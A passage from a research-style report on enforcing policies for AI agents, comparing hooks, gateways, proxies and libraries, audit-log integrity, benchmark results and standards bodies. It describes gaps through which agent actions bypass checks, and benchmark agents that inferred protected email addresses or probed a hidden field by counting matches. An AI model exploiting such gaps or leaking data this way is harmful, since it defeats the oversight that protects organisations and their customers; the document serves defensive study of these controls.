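| Caller's identity | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Permitted tools | 35 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| Arguments | 266 | 266 | 266 | 261 |
| Destination | 859 | 3 | 831 | 3 |
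| Frequency of calls | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Delegated authority | 336 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 1,540 | 345 | 1,173 | 347 |

The hook could not carry 1,188 of the 1,540 cases, or 77%. The test adapters, the code that feeds cases to each location, account for 857 of these, and for 878 of the 1,195 cases the gateway could not carry, according to Shaw's reading of the source code. For instance, the hook's adapter presents every tool as an MCP tool. It never presents the coding agent's own file and web tools, from which the hook could work out a destination.

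The 77% also depends on the mix of cases. More than half of them concern destinations, because the generator combined four network policies with 30 addresses and six paths. A typical company's policy would have a different mix, so the figure is not an estimate of how much of such a policy a hook can enforce.

Other gaps are in the product itself. For example, none of the three locations can pass on a credential's expiry time. A missing fact can also disable a rule in daily use. If the gateway has no destination settings, its requests reach the decision point without a destination. The decision point then marks a rule that permits only certain destinations as "not applicable" and allows the call. Only the log shows that the rule did not apply. The mail assistant's rule about example.com avoids this problem because the recipient is an argument, and both the gateway and the proxy carried all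 266 cases about arguments.

### Faults that leave the decision unchanged

To measure how well his test suite could detect faults, Shaw planted ten kinds of fault in the gateway, proxy and hook, one at a time. The suite flagged all 2,660 combinations of case and fault in which the fault could affect the result. The ten kinds came from the suite's own self-test, so this is only limited evidence that it would detect other faults.

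One fault the suite caught removed a call's arguments before the request reached the decision point. This changed the outcome in 120 of 217 cases. In the other 97, the missing arguments were visible only in the recorded request. Like a dropped subject line in the mail tests, such a fault stays hidden until the company writes a rule about the missing argument and that rule fails.

Shaw also made 149 small changes to the source code of the three locations. The suite detected 76 and missed 73. Many of the missed changes were harmless or in code the tests never ran, but one type was serious. The gateway or proxy could drop the field that records whose authority the agent is acting on, and the supplied test cases would still pass.

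He made another 350 changes to the two policy engines and the code they share, and 343 of the altered versions loaded. In 228 of these (66%), the engines disagreed about at least one case, so the decision point would have refused to decide such requests. In 86 (25%), the tests detected no change. Some of these changes don't affect behaviour, so 25% is an upper limit on the share of real faults that the tests missed.

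A second engine gives little protection against errors in code that both engines share, such as the code that reads addresses and file paths. Five altered versions changed both engines' answers in the same way, and only an expected result written by a person exposed them. The decision point also compares only which rules failed, so it misses faults that affect only how the engines change a request's arguments. Seven altered versions had faults of this kind, which could lead Oathpost to leave an access key in a request when it should have removed it. The second engine therefore helps less with masking rules than with blocking rules.

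Using one language model to check another raises the same problem of shared errors. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) had two agents work in sequence on 6,000 retail and financial tasks and scored the results with ordinary code. Both agents ran the same Mistral model. One broke the task's rules 39% of the time and the other 37%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on about 15% of tasks, but both failed on 36%. Of the tasks where at least one agent failed, both failed on 90%. This fell to 79% when the second agent ran another vendor's model. Some of the overlap may come from the first agent passing on bad work, but the pattern also appeared in designs where the agents didn't exchange anything. A company that uses a judge model should at least choose a different model from the one its agent runs.

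### What the checks cost in time

Shaw timed 3,080 calls in each of five runs on one laptop. The timings include the policy check and saving the log entry.

| Location | Median | Time within which 99% of calls finished |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 39.5 ms | 68.1 ms |
| Hook | 43.9 ms | 72.5 ms |
| Proxy | 54.7 ms | 90.8 ms |
| Gateway | 91.8 ms | 139.9 ms |

At the median time per check, a coding agent that makes 300 tool calls would spend about 12 seconds on checks through the library and 28 seconds through the gateway. This delay is noticeable but probably small compared with the time the model takes. The test program ran in the same process as the code it was timing, which probably lengthened the measured times somewhat.

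Shaw wrote Oathpost, its test suite, the generated cases and the list of faults, so the results show how well one developer's tests detect the faults he thought of. The cases are synthetic requests against a policy written for the tests. He has published the raw data, so anyone can recompute his numbers, but others can't repeat the experiments until he releases Oathpost's source code.

### Decisions without records

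A log can also lose its newest entries when a database crashes. The chain of hashes that Microsoft's lowest conformance level requires doesn't reveal the loss, because the remaining entries still match. If an agent issues a $450 refund and the database loses the last few seconds of its log, the shortened log passes the hash check even though the refund is missing.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested whether Oathpost avoids this. Oathpost's decision point saves each decision before it answers, and returns an error if the save fails. Shaw caused 13 kinds of failure in the decision point and the services it depends on, including crashes, freezes, broken network connections and full storage. Over 70 runs, a separate program compared 155,946 requests with the log. It found no decision that reached the client without being logged, no request with two decision records, and no record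 without a request.

To show that the comparison could detect a loss, he also ran a weakened version in which the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. In five runs, crashes erased the entries for seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. The APS rule that a runtime must write the audit record before it forwards a call is therefore worth having, provided that "write" means save to disk. Every log still passed its hash check, so a test of that rule has to compare the log with what the client received.

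The opposite error doesn't harm security, but it matters to auditors. In 287 cases, the log contained a decision but the client received no answer. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6% of the total, arrived after the client's two-second limit. A client that fails closed would have blocked those calls, so an "allow" in the log doesn't prove that an email went out.

Shaw also made 17,810 calls through the client library while the database, the decision point or a supporting service crashed. When an agent was set to fail closed, none of its calls ran without a logged "allow".

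At low load, the server spent about 45% of its time per decision saving that decision first. It could handle a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer organisation before more than 1% of them took over half a second. That is plenty for a mail assistant but could be too few for a company with thousands of busy agents. These measurements come from a single laptop.

### Correct enforcement of a faulty rule

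A system could pass all of these tests and still leak a social security number. One APS sample rule masks these numbers only in replies that contain "SSN" or "social security", so a conforming runtime must leave "The number we have for her is 123-45-6789" unchanged. If a company installed this rule in Oathpost's four locations, all four would presumably give the same result and let the number through.

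The condition may have been deliberate, since some order numbers have the same format and masking them would confuse customers. The company has to decide which mistake is worse and check for it in its own policy tests, because testing the runtime can't settle that choice. The risk-tier rule in Microsoft's bank-support experiment had a similar gap.

### A benchmark after the conformance tests

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (August 2026) measures both conformance and results for OBPE, a proxy between an agent and its tools. OBPE can block or narrow a request, and it can remove records or fields from the tool's result before the model receives them. The paper's authors work at Redpanda Data, which has a production version of OBPE.

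The conformance tests covered 25 obligations in 352 combinations of conditions. The researchers also deliberately altered the software, and the tests caught all 23 alterations that changed its behaviour. The benchmark had agents carry out 71 tasks, over 3,621 trials in total, on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track work and support requests. In 20 of the tasks, another model played an attacker who rephrased its requests after each reply.

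The main comparison used four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. All the agents had a prompt with six data-handling rules, and some also had OBPE. The researchers counted a security failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or a forbidden change went through.

| Outcome | Prompt rules only | Prompt rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any security failure | 57.6% | 0.2% |
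| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden change went through | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled, safely or not | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Useful work completed safely | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Some scenarios had many similar tasks, so the researchers gave every scenario equal weight. The effect was still large: OBPE reduced security failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

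The drop in fulfilled tasks is harder to interpret. OBPE was supposed to deny a request or hold it for approval in 12 of the 71 tasks, and to let only five tasks pass unchanged. Agents with OBPE fulfilled 90% of those five, which are too few to estimate how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

In a separate comparison, run only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers replaced OBPE with a second model that reviewed the agent's replies. Security failures occurred in 58.6% of those trials and in none of the trials with OBPE. The reviewer could keep a secret out of the final answer, but by then the secret had already reached the agent's model and any forbidden change had already happened. This supports the case for checking tool results, which APS leaves out.

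OBPE applied its policy correctly but still allowed some leaks. In four of 1,065 trials, the agent's answer contained a protected email address that the agent had never received. It had worked this out from a person's name and the format of the organisation's other addresses. In another trial, the agent searched a hidden email field for fragments such as "yara" and learned from the number of matches that a matching address existed.

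The benchmark also exposed a fault that the conformance tests had missed. In 116 trials of the main comparison, the mock services mishandled a query after OBPE had added its own conditions to it, and sometimes returned more records than the query permitted. Excluding those trials only changed the reduction in security failures from 41.2 points to 40.5. But none of the 352 combinations covered the path where the fault occurred, so a product could pass the conformance tests with a similar fault somewhere more important.

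### Actions that never reach a check

Even in a conforming system, a correct rule cannot stop an action that bypasses it. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* describes a program that converts one agent definition, including its permissions, into the formats of seven coding tools. All 237 definitions converted without errors. The program also rejected all 10 files that the author had tampered with, all 15 definitions that claimed forbidden tools, and all 20 forbidden commands and paths. According to the paper, these tests only confirm that hand-written detectors match inputs built to trigger them.

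The coding tools differ in what they do with the converted files. Claude Code reads the list of permitted tools and rejects any others. Codex, Windsurf, OpenCode and Kiro do little or nothing to enforce such a list, according to the paper. A company could therefore write one definition and convert it perfectly, yet Claude Code would enforce it while Kiro could ignore it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues publish a capability matrix for their enforcement library, AgentAssert, which lists where enforcement is impossible in each framework. They also separate frameworks that can stop an action from those that can only withhold its result afterwards. Frameworks in the second group might still advertise that "enforcement" is switched on. A specification could require every product to publish a similar matrix, which would take vendors little work and give buyers more information than a conformance logo.

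An earlier version of their library also stored the same fact in two different structures, a fault that a shared data format is meant to prevent. A rule about personal data worked when the library enforced it, but the part that measured compliance couldn't find the field and treated the condition as false. As a result, the same contract had two compliance rates, and no error message appeared.

Shaw mentions two other recent projects. One, guardscope, predicts which of 15 routes for an agent's actions a control can check, then watches the operating system's kernel to classify each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. That would complement Shaw's own tests, which assume that the action reaches a check. The other, GatewayBench, compares seven MCP gateways on task completion, efficient use of tools and resistance to attacks, but doesn't compare gateways with hooks, proxies or libraries.

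ActPlane, the kernel-level system that Zheng and colleagues built, covers some of the actions that other checks miss. On a benchmark based on rules from real software projects, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many violations as four alternatives: a prompt filter, pattern matching on tool calls, a system that tracks information flow between tool calls, and a kernel check that gave the agent no explanation. The last comparison suggests that ActPlane's feedback helped as well as its coverage. Its feedback identifies the broken rule and how to comply, for instance by running the tests before saving a change, so the agent can correct itself.

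ActPlane slowed agents' work by 1.9%, and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%. In a second benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, an agent wrote the safety rules and ActPlane loaded them before each task. This prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without ActPlane. That figure doesn't show how much of the remaining quarter was due to faulty rules and how much to actions that the kernel check couldn't recognise.

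## Why might vendors and developers not adopt a shared standard?

A company can write its rules in a shared format today, but the rules have no effect until its framework, gateway and cloud service support that format. Usually another company has to add that support, which may bring it little benefit.

### What cloud providers would give up

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer policy controls as part of their agent platforms. A customer with two hundred rules in one provider's console has a strong reason to stay, and a shared format would weaken that reason. Providers can also sell the checks as a service. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* shows developers how to use hooks in Strands, Amazon's open-source framework, to add three checkpoints that call Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's commercial filtering service. Developers could use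 the same hooks to call a competitor's filter, but they would have to work out how to connect it.

These companies do share standards when it suits them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are all top-tier members of the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP. In October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba each gave the foundation a project. Alibaba contributed a sandbox for running agents' code, and Alibaba's Xiaobin Xu said the company didn't want a single company to define the project's future.

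However, the projects vendors have donated mostly make agents easier to build, connect or run, which brings in more paying users of models and clouds. A portable policy format also makes it easier for customers to leave. A provider might accept that if it were losing more sales to security worries than the format would put at risk. This is plausible for banks and other large customers that use several clouds, but there is little public evidence for it. Incentives therefore look like a serious obstacle for cloud platforms and a much smaller one for open-source frameworks, which have no console that they need customers to keep using.

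### Tools that outside checks can't reach

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, has checks that run before and after a tool call. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, they apply only to functions the developer has defined. They don't run for hosted tools, which OpenAI executes on its own servers, or for the kit's built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and editing files. By May 2026 OpenAI had also listed handoffs, in which one agent passes a task to another, as outside these checks.

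Other companies' policy products inherit the gaps in the agent frameworks they support. Arcjet sells a policy service with adapters for OpenAI agents in JavaScript and Python, but its *OpenAI Agents agent guard* states that neither adapter covers hosted tools, MCP, agents used as tools, or computer and shell tools. A shared policy format wouldn't fix this, because the adapters have no place to attach to those tools.

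A workaround exists for part of the gap. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes an approval mechanism that pauses a run before sensitive steps, including shell commands and some MCP actions. The application saves the run's state, approves or rejects the step, and resumes the run. A program can make this decision instead of a person, so a company could send each paused step to its own decision point. OpenAI recommends a similar arrangement for authorised cybersecurity work, in which a separate policy component receives the exact proposed action and the agent fails closed if the review times out.

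When a tool runs on a provider's servers, the customer can switch it off and supply its own function instead. Otherwise, the provider has to run the customer's policy itself or query the customer's decision point before each call. Neither is technically difficult, although the second would require the provider to wait for the customer's server to answer. The access problem therefore depends largely on whether providers have an incentive to help.

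### Four frameworks with different hooks

The developer's own code can intercept more, but the points where it can do so differ between frameworks. Anthropic offers hooks, LangChain offers middleware (*Custom middleware*), and Google's ADK offers plugins (*Plugins*).

| Framework | Checks on messages | Checks on tool calls | What a policy author has to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | First agent's initial input; last agent's final output | Before and after the developer's own functions | Input checks run alongside the model by default, so a tool may run before a check fails |
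| Anthropic Agent SDK | When a user submits a prompt | Before and after a tool runs | If a check crashes, the call continues to the normal permission rules by default |
| LangChain | Before and after each model call | Around each tool call | A wrapper can run the same tool several times |
| Google ADK | Before and after each model call | Before and after each tool call | The first plugin that returns a value stops the later ones |

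All four can enforce the mail assistant's recipient rule if send_email is an ordinary function. Masking the card number in the customer's email is harder, because the email arrives as a tool result. Anthropic's hook, LangChain's wrapper and Google's plugin can replace the result before the model reads it. OpenAI's check can only accept the result, replace it with a rejection message or stop the run, so the developer would have to return the masked email as the rejection message.

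The frameworks also treat failures differently. In Anthropic's kit, a hook that runs before a tool call blocks the call if it times out, but lets the call continue if it crashes, unless the developer has chosen the blocking option. Google's kit passes the error to the application. LangChain advises middleware authors not to "let middleware errors crash the agent". That is good advice for a logger, but a policy check that follows it by catching the error and continuing allows the action whenever the check fails. ACS requires a denial after any error, so an adapter for it needs different code in each framework.

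The order of plugins can matter too. A Google plugin can return a stored answer to save the cost of a model call. If it is listed before the policy plugin, the policy plugin never checks the request.

Adapters can hide many of these differences. In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessadda-Vial (2026) of PwC converts agents from LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's kit into one common description of their prompts, tools, models and dependencies. In the configurations she tested, the conversion kept the information that a company needs for governance. However, a description of an agent doesn't stop a tool call. Microsoft's ACS adapters can stop one, but only where the framework provides a hook, so their coverage is partial.

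At least the framework makers aren't opposed to outside rules. Google lists policy enforcement as a typical use of plugins, and its safety guidance suggests checking calls against external policies.

### Designs that change before a standard is finished

Anthropic's hook documentation ties many details to particular versions of Claude Code, so an adapter that was correct for one version may need revision for a later one. Before version 2.1.208, for example, a tool call could still proceed if the user interrupted the run while a check was pending.

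Standards also change. In July 2026, twenty months after its release, MCP dropped sessions, which had linked together a client's successive requests to a server. A gateway that relied on sessions to connect a tool call with earlier ones now needs another identifier. Without one, it can't apply a rule such as "no outside mail after reading a confidential file". A list of three or eight interception points settled in 2026 could also become outdated as agents share memory, start subagents or write programs instead of calling tools.

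The basic cycle, in which a model requests an action and other software carries it out, has been more stable than the features around it. As long as that cycle remains, checks can run before and after each action, and all four frameworks have hooks for both. A standard could require checks at these two points and leave newer ones to optional extensions, much as the OWASP standard combines a small core with profiles.

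MCP's history also suggests that users will accept a disruptive change if the standard is useful enough. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that infrastructure providers and tool vendors adapted within days and that tool calls surged over the summer, though its account is probably favourable because it promotes MCP. The July release also introduced a formal policy for retiring old features, which the policy drafts could copy with little effort. The risk of a standard going out of date is therefore a good reason to avoid a long mandatory list of interception points, but a weak reason to have no standard at all.

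### What the checks cost, and who saves

Developers may object to the delay that policy checks add. OpenAI runs input checks alongside the model by default to reduce this delay, even though the model may use tokens or run a tool before a check fails. The objection is weak for fixed rules, since Shaw measured delays of well under a tenth of a second in most cases. It is stronger for judged rules, which may need a second model call.

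Blocked work is the greater cost. If a policy wrongly denies a fraction p of legitimate tool calls, and the errors are independent, the probability that a run of n calls meets at least one wrong denial is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each call has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly denied, the chance of at least one wrong denial in a run is about 0.2% for the mail assistant, which makes two calls, but 26% for a coding agent that makes 300. In practice, errors cluster because a bad rule misfires on every similar call, so some runs would have many wrong denials and others none. A developer of a long-running agent still has good reason to worry about a rule that appears to be 99.9% accurate.

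These are costs of enforcing policies, and a company with home-made checks pays them too. A standard mainly affects the work of writing and maintaining rules. Take a company with r rules and k frameworks, and let one adapter cost as much work as a rules. Without a standard, someone writes every rule k times, which takes r × k units of work. With one, the company writes each rule once and needs an adapter for each framework, which takes r + a × k. The standard saves work when:

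r(k − 1) > a × k

A company that uses one framework saves no work by adopting a shared standard, because it writes each rule once either way and would also need an adapter. With three frameworks, and adapters that each take as much work as writing ten rules, the standard saves work only if the company has more than 15 rules. This calculation leaves out later edits, which favour the standard because the company would otherwise have to make each edit in every framework.

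A team with one agent and three rules is therefore right to ignore these drafts, and many developers are probably in that position. But if the framework's maker supplies the adapter, a is close to zero for the customer, and the standard is worthwhile once the customer uses a second framework. Support inside the frameworks matters more to adoption than adding features to the policy format.

### Overlapping drafts

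A vendor may also wait because it can't tell which draft will last, and each vendor that waits gives the others more reason to do the same. The number of drafts is still growing. ONUG's *Agentic Control Plane Working Group*, part of an industry collaboration on enterprise infrastructure, is drafting its own framework for policies, permissions and runtime controls. Docker, which makes software for packaging applications, has a format that stores an agent's permissions inside its container image.

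In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) found less direct duplication between those two bodies' work on AI than one might expect. Some of the efforts to specify agent policies also overlap less than their names suggest. One system could use Docker's format to limit what a container may do, OWASP's messages to connect an agent to a decision point, and an ACS file to hold the rules. However, APS and ACS do compete for the same role.

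Competing formats can merge. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how A2A, a protocol for delegating work between agents, incorporated ideas from an earlier protocol, ACP. To merge policy formats, developers would first have to agree on which decisions a policy can return and what the software must do after each.

### Where a standard could find a home

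A neutral host could make such a merger easier. OWASP already hosts the Agent Control Standard, and the Cloud Security Alliance is developing AARM. APS and ACS have no comparable host.

The Agentic AI Foundation has the most relevant membership. It grew from 146 members in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) to 305 in October, and its new associate members include NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The foundation has created a sandbox phase for early projects, intended to settle their governance before it becomes hard to change. The sandbox phase would suit a draft like APS, and Microsoft, as a founding member, could propose ACS.

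So far none of the foundation's ten projects is a policy specification. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) lists them as MCP, A2A, AGENTS.md, goose, agentgateway and Agent Router, plus the four October additions:

- **Agent Skills**, from Anthropic, is a format for packaged instructions and scripts.
- **Open Responses**, from OpenAI, is a common format for requests to models and their outputs.
- **OpenEnv**, from Hugging Face, is a framework for environments in which developers train agents.
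- **OpenSandbox**, from Alibaba, provides isolated places to run agents and their code.

Open Responses could be useful to a policy standard, because checks on model input need a common message format and a neutral organization already hosts this one. The project closest to policy is agentgateway, which routes traffic between agents, models and tools. SecurityBrief US reported that it supports rules in Common Expression Language, a small language for writing conditions. These rules can cover only traffic that passes through the gateway.

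In May, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Working Groups* page listed seven groups, none dedicated to a policy format. However, the groups for security and privacy, identity and trust, and governance and regulation could each start work on one.

Four older standards bodies are also possible hosts:

| Host | Nearest existing work | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Authentication of bots that visit websites; publishers' preferences about AI use | Anyone can take part | Mainly writes network protocols; the agent policy drafts are individual submissions |
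| OASIS | XACML, an access-control language | Long experience with policy rules | XACML never became popular with application developers |
| OpenID Foundation | AuthZEN, an interface to decision points | Has already standardised part of the problem | Focuses on identity and access, so masking text is a poor fit |
| W3C | ODRL, a language for permissions and duties | A patent policy designed for royalty-free use | Focuses on the web |

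Despite their related titles, the two IETF groups do not address what a company allows its own agent to do. As Flanagan explains, the preferences group lets publishers state how AI systems may use their content, but it provides no enforcement. The bot group helps websites verify automated visitors.

The Agentic AI Foundation seems the best body to specify the hooks, the context and the duties of the runtime, because the companies that would have to implement them are already members. Its weakness is that those members also sell policy consoles, and the chair of its governing board works at Amazon's cloud division. The OpenID Foundation could continue to specify the request that an enforcement point sends to a decision point.

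### XACML had most of the answers

Access control has had a complete vendor-neutral standard. OASIS approved the first version of XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, in 2003 and the third in 2013. XACML includes a rule language, formats for requests and decisions, and an architecture with separate decision and enforcement points.

XACML also specifies several things that the agent drafts leave open. A policy author chooses how to combine conflicting rules, for instance by letting any denial override the other results. The combined result can be "permit", "deny", "not applicable" or "indeterminate", and it can include obligations for the enforcement point. A rule can mark a fact as required, and if that fact is missing, the rule returns "indeterminate" instead of failing silently, as a Rego rule can when a field is missing.

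Large organisations such as banks and government agencies used XACML, an XML-based standard for access policies, through specialised products, but most application developers kept writing access checks in their own code. One likely reason was that the XML was verbose. Testing whether an address ends in "@example.com" takes several lines, because the policy has to identify the comparison function, the data type and the category of the attribute. Developers also had to run a decision point and supply it with facts, when an "if" statement would do for a single application.

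XACML solved a problem for companies with many applications, but the developers of each application had to do the work. The adapter calculation above shows the same mismatch. Agent standards can borrow XACML's treatment of errors and conflicts without its syntax, and they should be easy to use for someone with one agent and three rules.

### Open Policy Agent spread as a program

Styra started Open Policy Agent in 2016 and gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in 2018. No standards body ever approved its policy language, Rego. Developers could download the program for free, write a short rule and get a decision the same day.

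Open Policy Agent could also plug into Kubernetes, which can have an outside program approve or reject a change before accepting it. It became a common choice for this, and Kubernetes's developers didn't have to adopt its policy language, Rego, or even know about it. Policy engines can connect in a similar way to agent frameworks that have hooks before and after each tool call, but not to hosted tools without hooks.

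A successful program can create much of the portability that companies want from a standard, but its users then depend on the people who maintain it. Version 1.0 of Open Policy Agent, released in December 2024, made keywords such as "if" compulsory where older policies had omitted them, so many users had to update their files or run them in a compatibility mode. The project's neutral host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, has limited this dependence. It kept the project when Apple hired the founders in 2025.

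Microsoft's ACS could spread through a shared core that developers install because it works. That would give companies portable rules sooner than a standards committee could.

### AuthZEN standardises the question and the answer

The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN group, which began work in 2023, chose a much smaller task than XACML. Its interface defines how an enforcement point asks for a decision and how the decision point replies, and leaves the rule language to each product. For the mail assistant, a request could be:

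```json
{
  "subject": {"type": "agent", "id": "mail-assistant"},
  "action": {"name": "send_email"},
  "resource": {"type": "mailbox", "id": "mallory@example.net"},
  "context": {"employee": "anna@example.com"}
}
```

The subject is whoever wants to act, the resource is the target, and the context holds any other facts. The reply to this request would be:

```json
{"decision": false}
```

Vendors of competing engines have demonstrated the interface by connecting their products to the same sample application. This was practical because the interface's small scope let each vendor keep its own language.

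This interface would handle the recipient rule well but not masking, because its decision can only be true or false. Two vendors could put masked text in the extra context that a reply can include, but they would have to agree on the format themselves. AuthZEN also doesn't specify where some facts belong. One adapter might treat the recipient as the resource, as above, and another might put it in the context next to the employee. The same rule would then work with only one of them.

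AuthZEN suggests that competitors can agree on a narrow interface sooner than on a policy language. An agent standard could use AuthZEN's request format for tool calls and add what it lacks: fixed fields for common facts, a way to return changed content, and rules for what the runtime must do after each decision.

### MCP found users before it found a neutral host

MCP is the most encouraging precedent because rivals adopted it even though it came from one company. Anthropic developed it internally and released it in November 2024. Within about a year, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported the protocol. Anthropic did not give it to the foundation until December 2025. The lack of a neutral host therefore does not mean that ACS will fail.

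MCP had an advantage that a policy format lacks, however. Each new server gave every compatible application another tool, and each new application gave every server more users. The mail assistant's rule about example.com is useless to other companies. A shared policy format benefits them only by making it easier to connect frameworks to policy products. If five policy products each need an adapter for six frameworks, developers must write 30 adapters. With a common interface they need 11, one for each product and framework. Most of that saving goes to security vendors and their customers, but framework makers do part of the work.

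MCP's success has not settled the policy question either. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, say MCP is necessary for connecting systems but does not fully solve the problem of governing them. MCP servers still have inconsistent permission models, and companies depend on their own isolation, audits and approvals.

The clearest difference between MCP and ACS is early support from competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic's direct rival, adopted MCP early, while ACS launched without comparable backing from Microsoft's largest rivals.

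## Could regulators, auditors or buyers bring a standard about?

Regulators and large customers can also push suppliers towards a standard. The European Union has a fixed procedure for this. Lawmakers set a general duty, such as keeping logs, and the European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the technical requirements for it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the resulting harmonised standards help AI providers demonstrate compliance. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities presume that a product conforming to it meets the duties it covers. A company may comply in another way, but then it must show that it meets those duties.

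A large buyer can get a similar result by writing a standard into its contracts. In both cases, suppliers build only what the law or the contract requires. If a law requires logs, every vendor can supply them in its own format. To bring about a shared policy format, a law or contract would have to require one specifically.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has duties on risk management, logging and human oversight, but only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as CV-sorting software, credit scoring and exam scoring. "Agent" is not a legal category. As Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, explain, an agent's duties depend on where it operates, what it does and whose rights it affects. The mail assistant would normally fall outside the high-risk rules. If the same company built a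 hiring agent that ranks applicants and emails rejections, three articles would matter most:

- **Article 9** requires a risk management system that, as Kaptein and colleagues summarise it, covers the system's entire lifecycle.
- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically over its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, gives three purposes: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after its release, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.
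- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* sets out.

None of these passages mentions a policy engine. The closest text is in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, which refers to "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself". A check on send_email that runs outside the model fits that description, unlike a sentence in the prompt. But a recital guides the interpretation of a law without creating a duty, and this one applies only "where appropriate". Nannini and colleagues argue from Article 15, on cybersecurity, that a high-risk agent complies only if software outside the model makes the forbidden action impossible. If regulators agree, the law would require enforcement points but not a common format for the rules.

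The company would have some time to prepare. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that a law delaying key obligations took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that standards were not ready. CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

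### Whether the coming standards reach an agent's policies

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet from July, lists the main European standards projects. None of their titles refers to agents. Four of the drafts cover subjects close to agent policies: risk management (CEN's *AI Risk Management*, 2026), logging (part of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*), human oversight (another part of that framework, published in Germany as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and cybersecurity (CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026).

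| Draft | Article | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | A process for finding, judging and reducing risks |
| Logging | 12 | Which events to log, how long to keep them, how to protect them |
| Human oversight | 14 | Reaction time, overload, override, reversal, moving to a safe state |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | Security of AI systems, probably including an agent's access rights |

The tables of contents of the first three drafts show no chapter on interception points, policy decisions or a rule format. The cybersecurity draft may come closer, because Nannini and colleagues expect it to address where software enforces an agent's access rights. They infer this mostly from the law, since the working drafts were confidential when they wrote.

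A policy specification would be most obviously useful under the logging draft, which requires providers to work out which events they must log. A denied tool call is a natural candidate. If APS, ACS and the OWASP standard recorded a denial in the same fields, a provider could use any of them as evidence. Regulation therefore seems more likely to standardise the records of policy decisions than the rules themselves. The draft's catalogue entry gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties apply to the hiring agent. An international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage.

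### NIST's work on agents

The American work began later and is less advanced. On 8 January 2026 NIST published a request for information on AI agents, with comments due by 9 March, and in February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Nannini and colleagues, the topics include indirect prompt injection, data poisoning, governance controls and the management of agents' identities, which is one of six priorities.

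Rules that depend on the employee's role require a reliable way to establish which agent is acting and for whom, so work on identity would help with them. But an identity standard wouldn't determine what that agent may do, or what the software must do after a denial.

NIST can't force companies to follow its documents, but federal agencies can make doing so a condition of purchase. FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, bases its requirements on NIST's catalogue of security controls. If NIST added controls for agents and FedRAMP adopted them, vendors would have to meet them to sell to the government. A request for information is several steps away from such a requirement.

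### Two rows of Microsoft's table

Microsoft's conformance guide already includes a table that matches the levels of its Agent Governance Toolkit (AGT) to the AI Act and several other regimes, including DORA (the EU's law on digital resilience in finance), HIPAA (US health privacy) and FedRAMP. Microsoft calls the table "indicative" and leaves the final judgement to the customer's lawyers. But its last column is headed "What AGT conformance satisfies", which a hurried buyer could easily take as a promise of compliance.

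**Article 12, logging.** Microsoft matches this article to the Baseline level, describes the duty as "tamper-evident logging", and lists that level's chain of hashes as the requirement. But the first two paragraphs of Article 12 concern which events the log contains and don't mention tampering.

Suppose the hiring agent's provider replaces the model, and the new one ranks older applicants lower. A hash-chained log could hold every email and policy decision but have no entry showing that the model changed. That log would meet Microsoft's requirement but not the article's, which covers events relevant to identifying a substantial modification. CEN's logging draft also mentions changes in accuracy, security status and data quality as possible events to log. Where harm is irreversible, the draft requires providers to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. Hash chaining would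 help with the draft's section on protecting logs, but it can't add missing events or preserve old ones.

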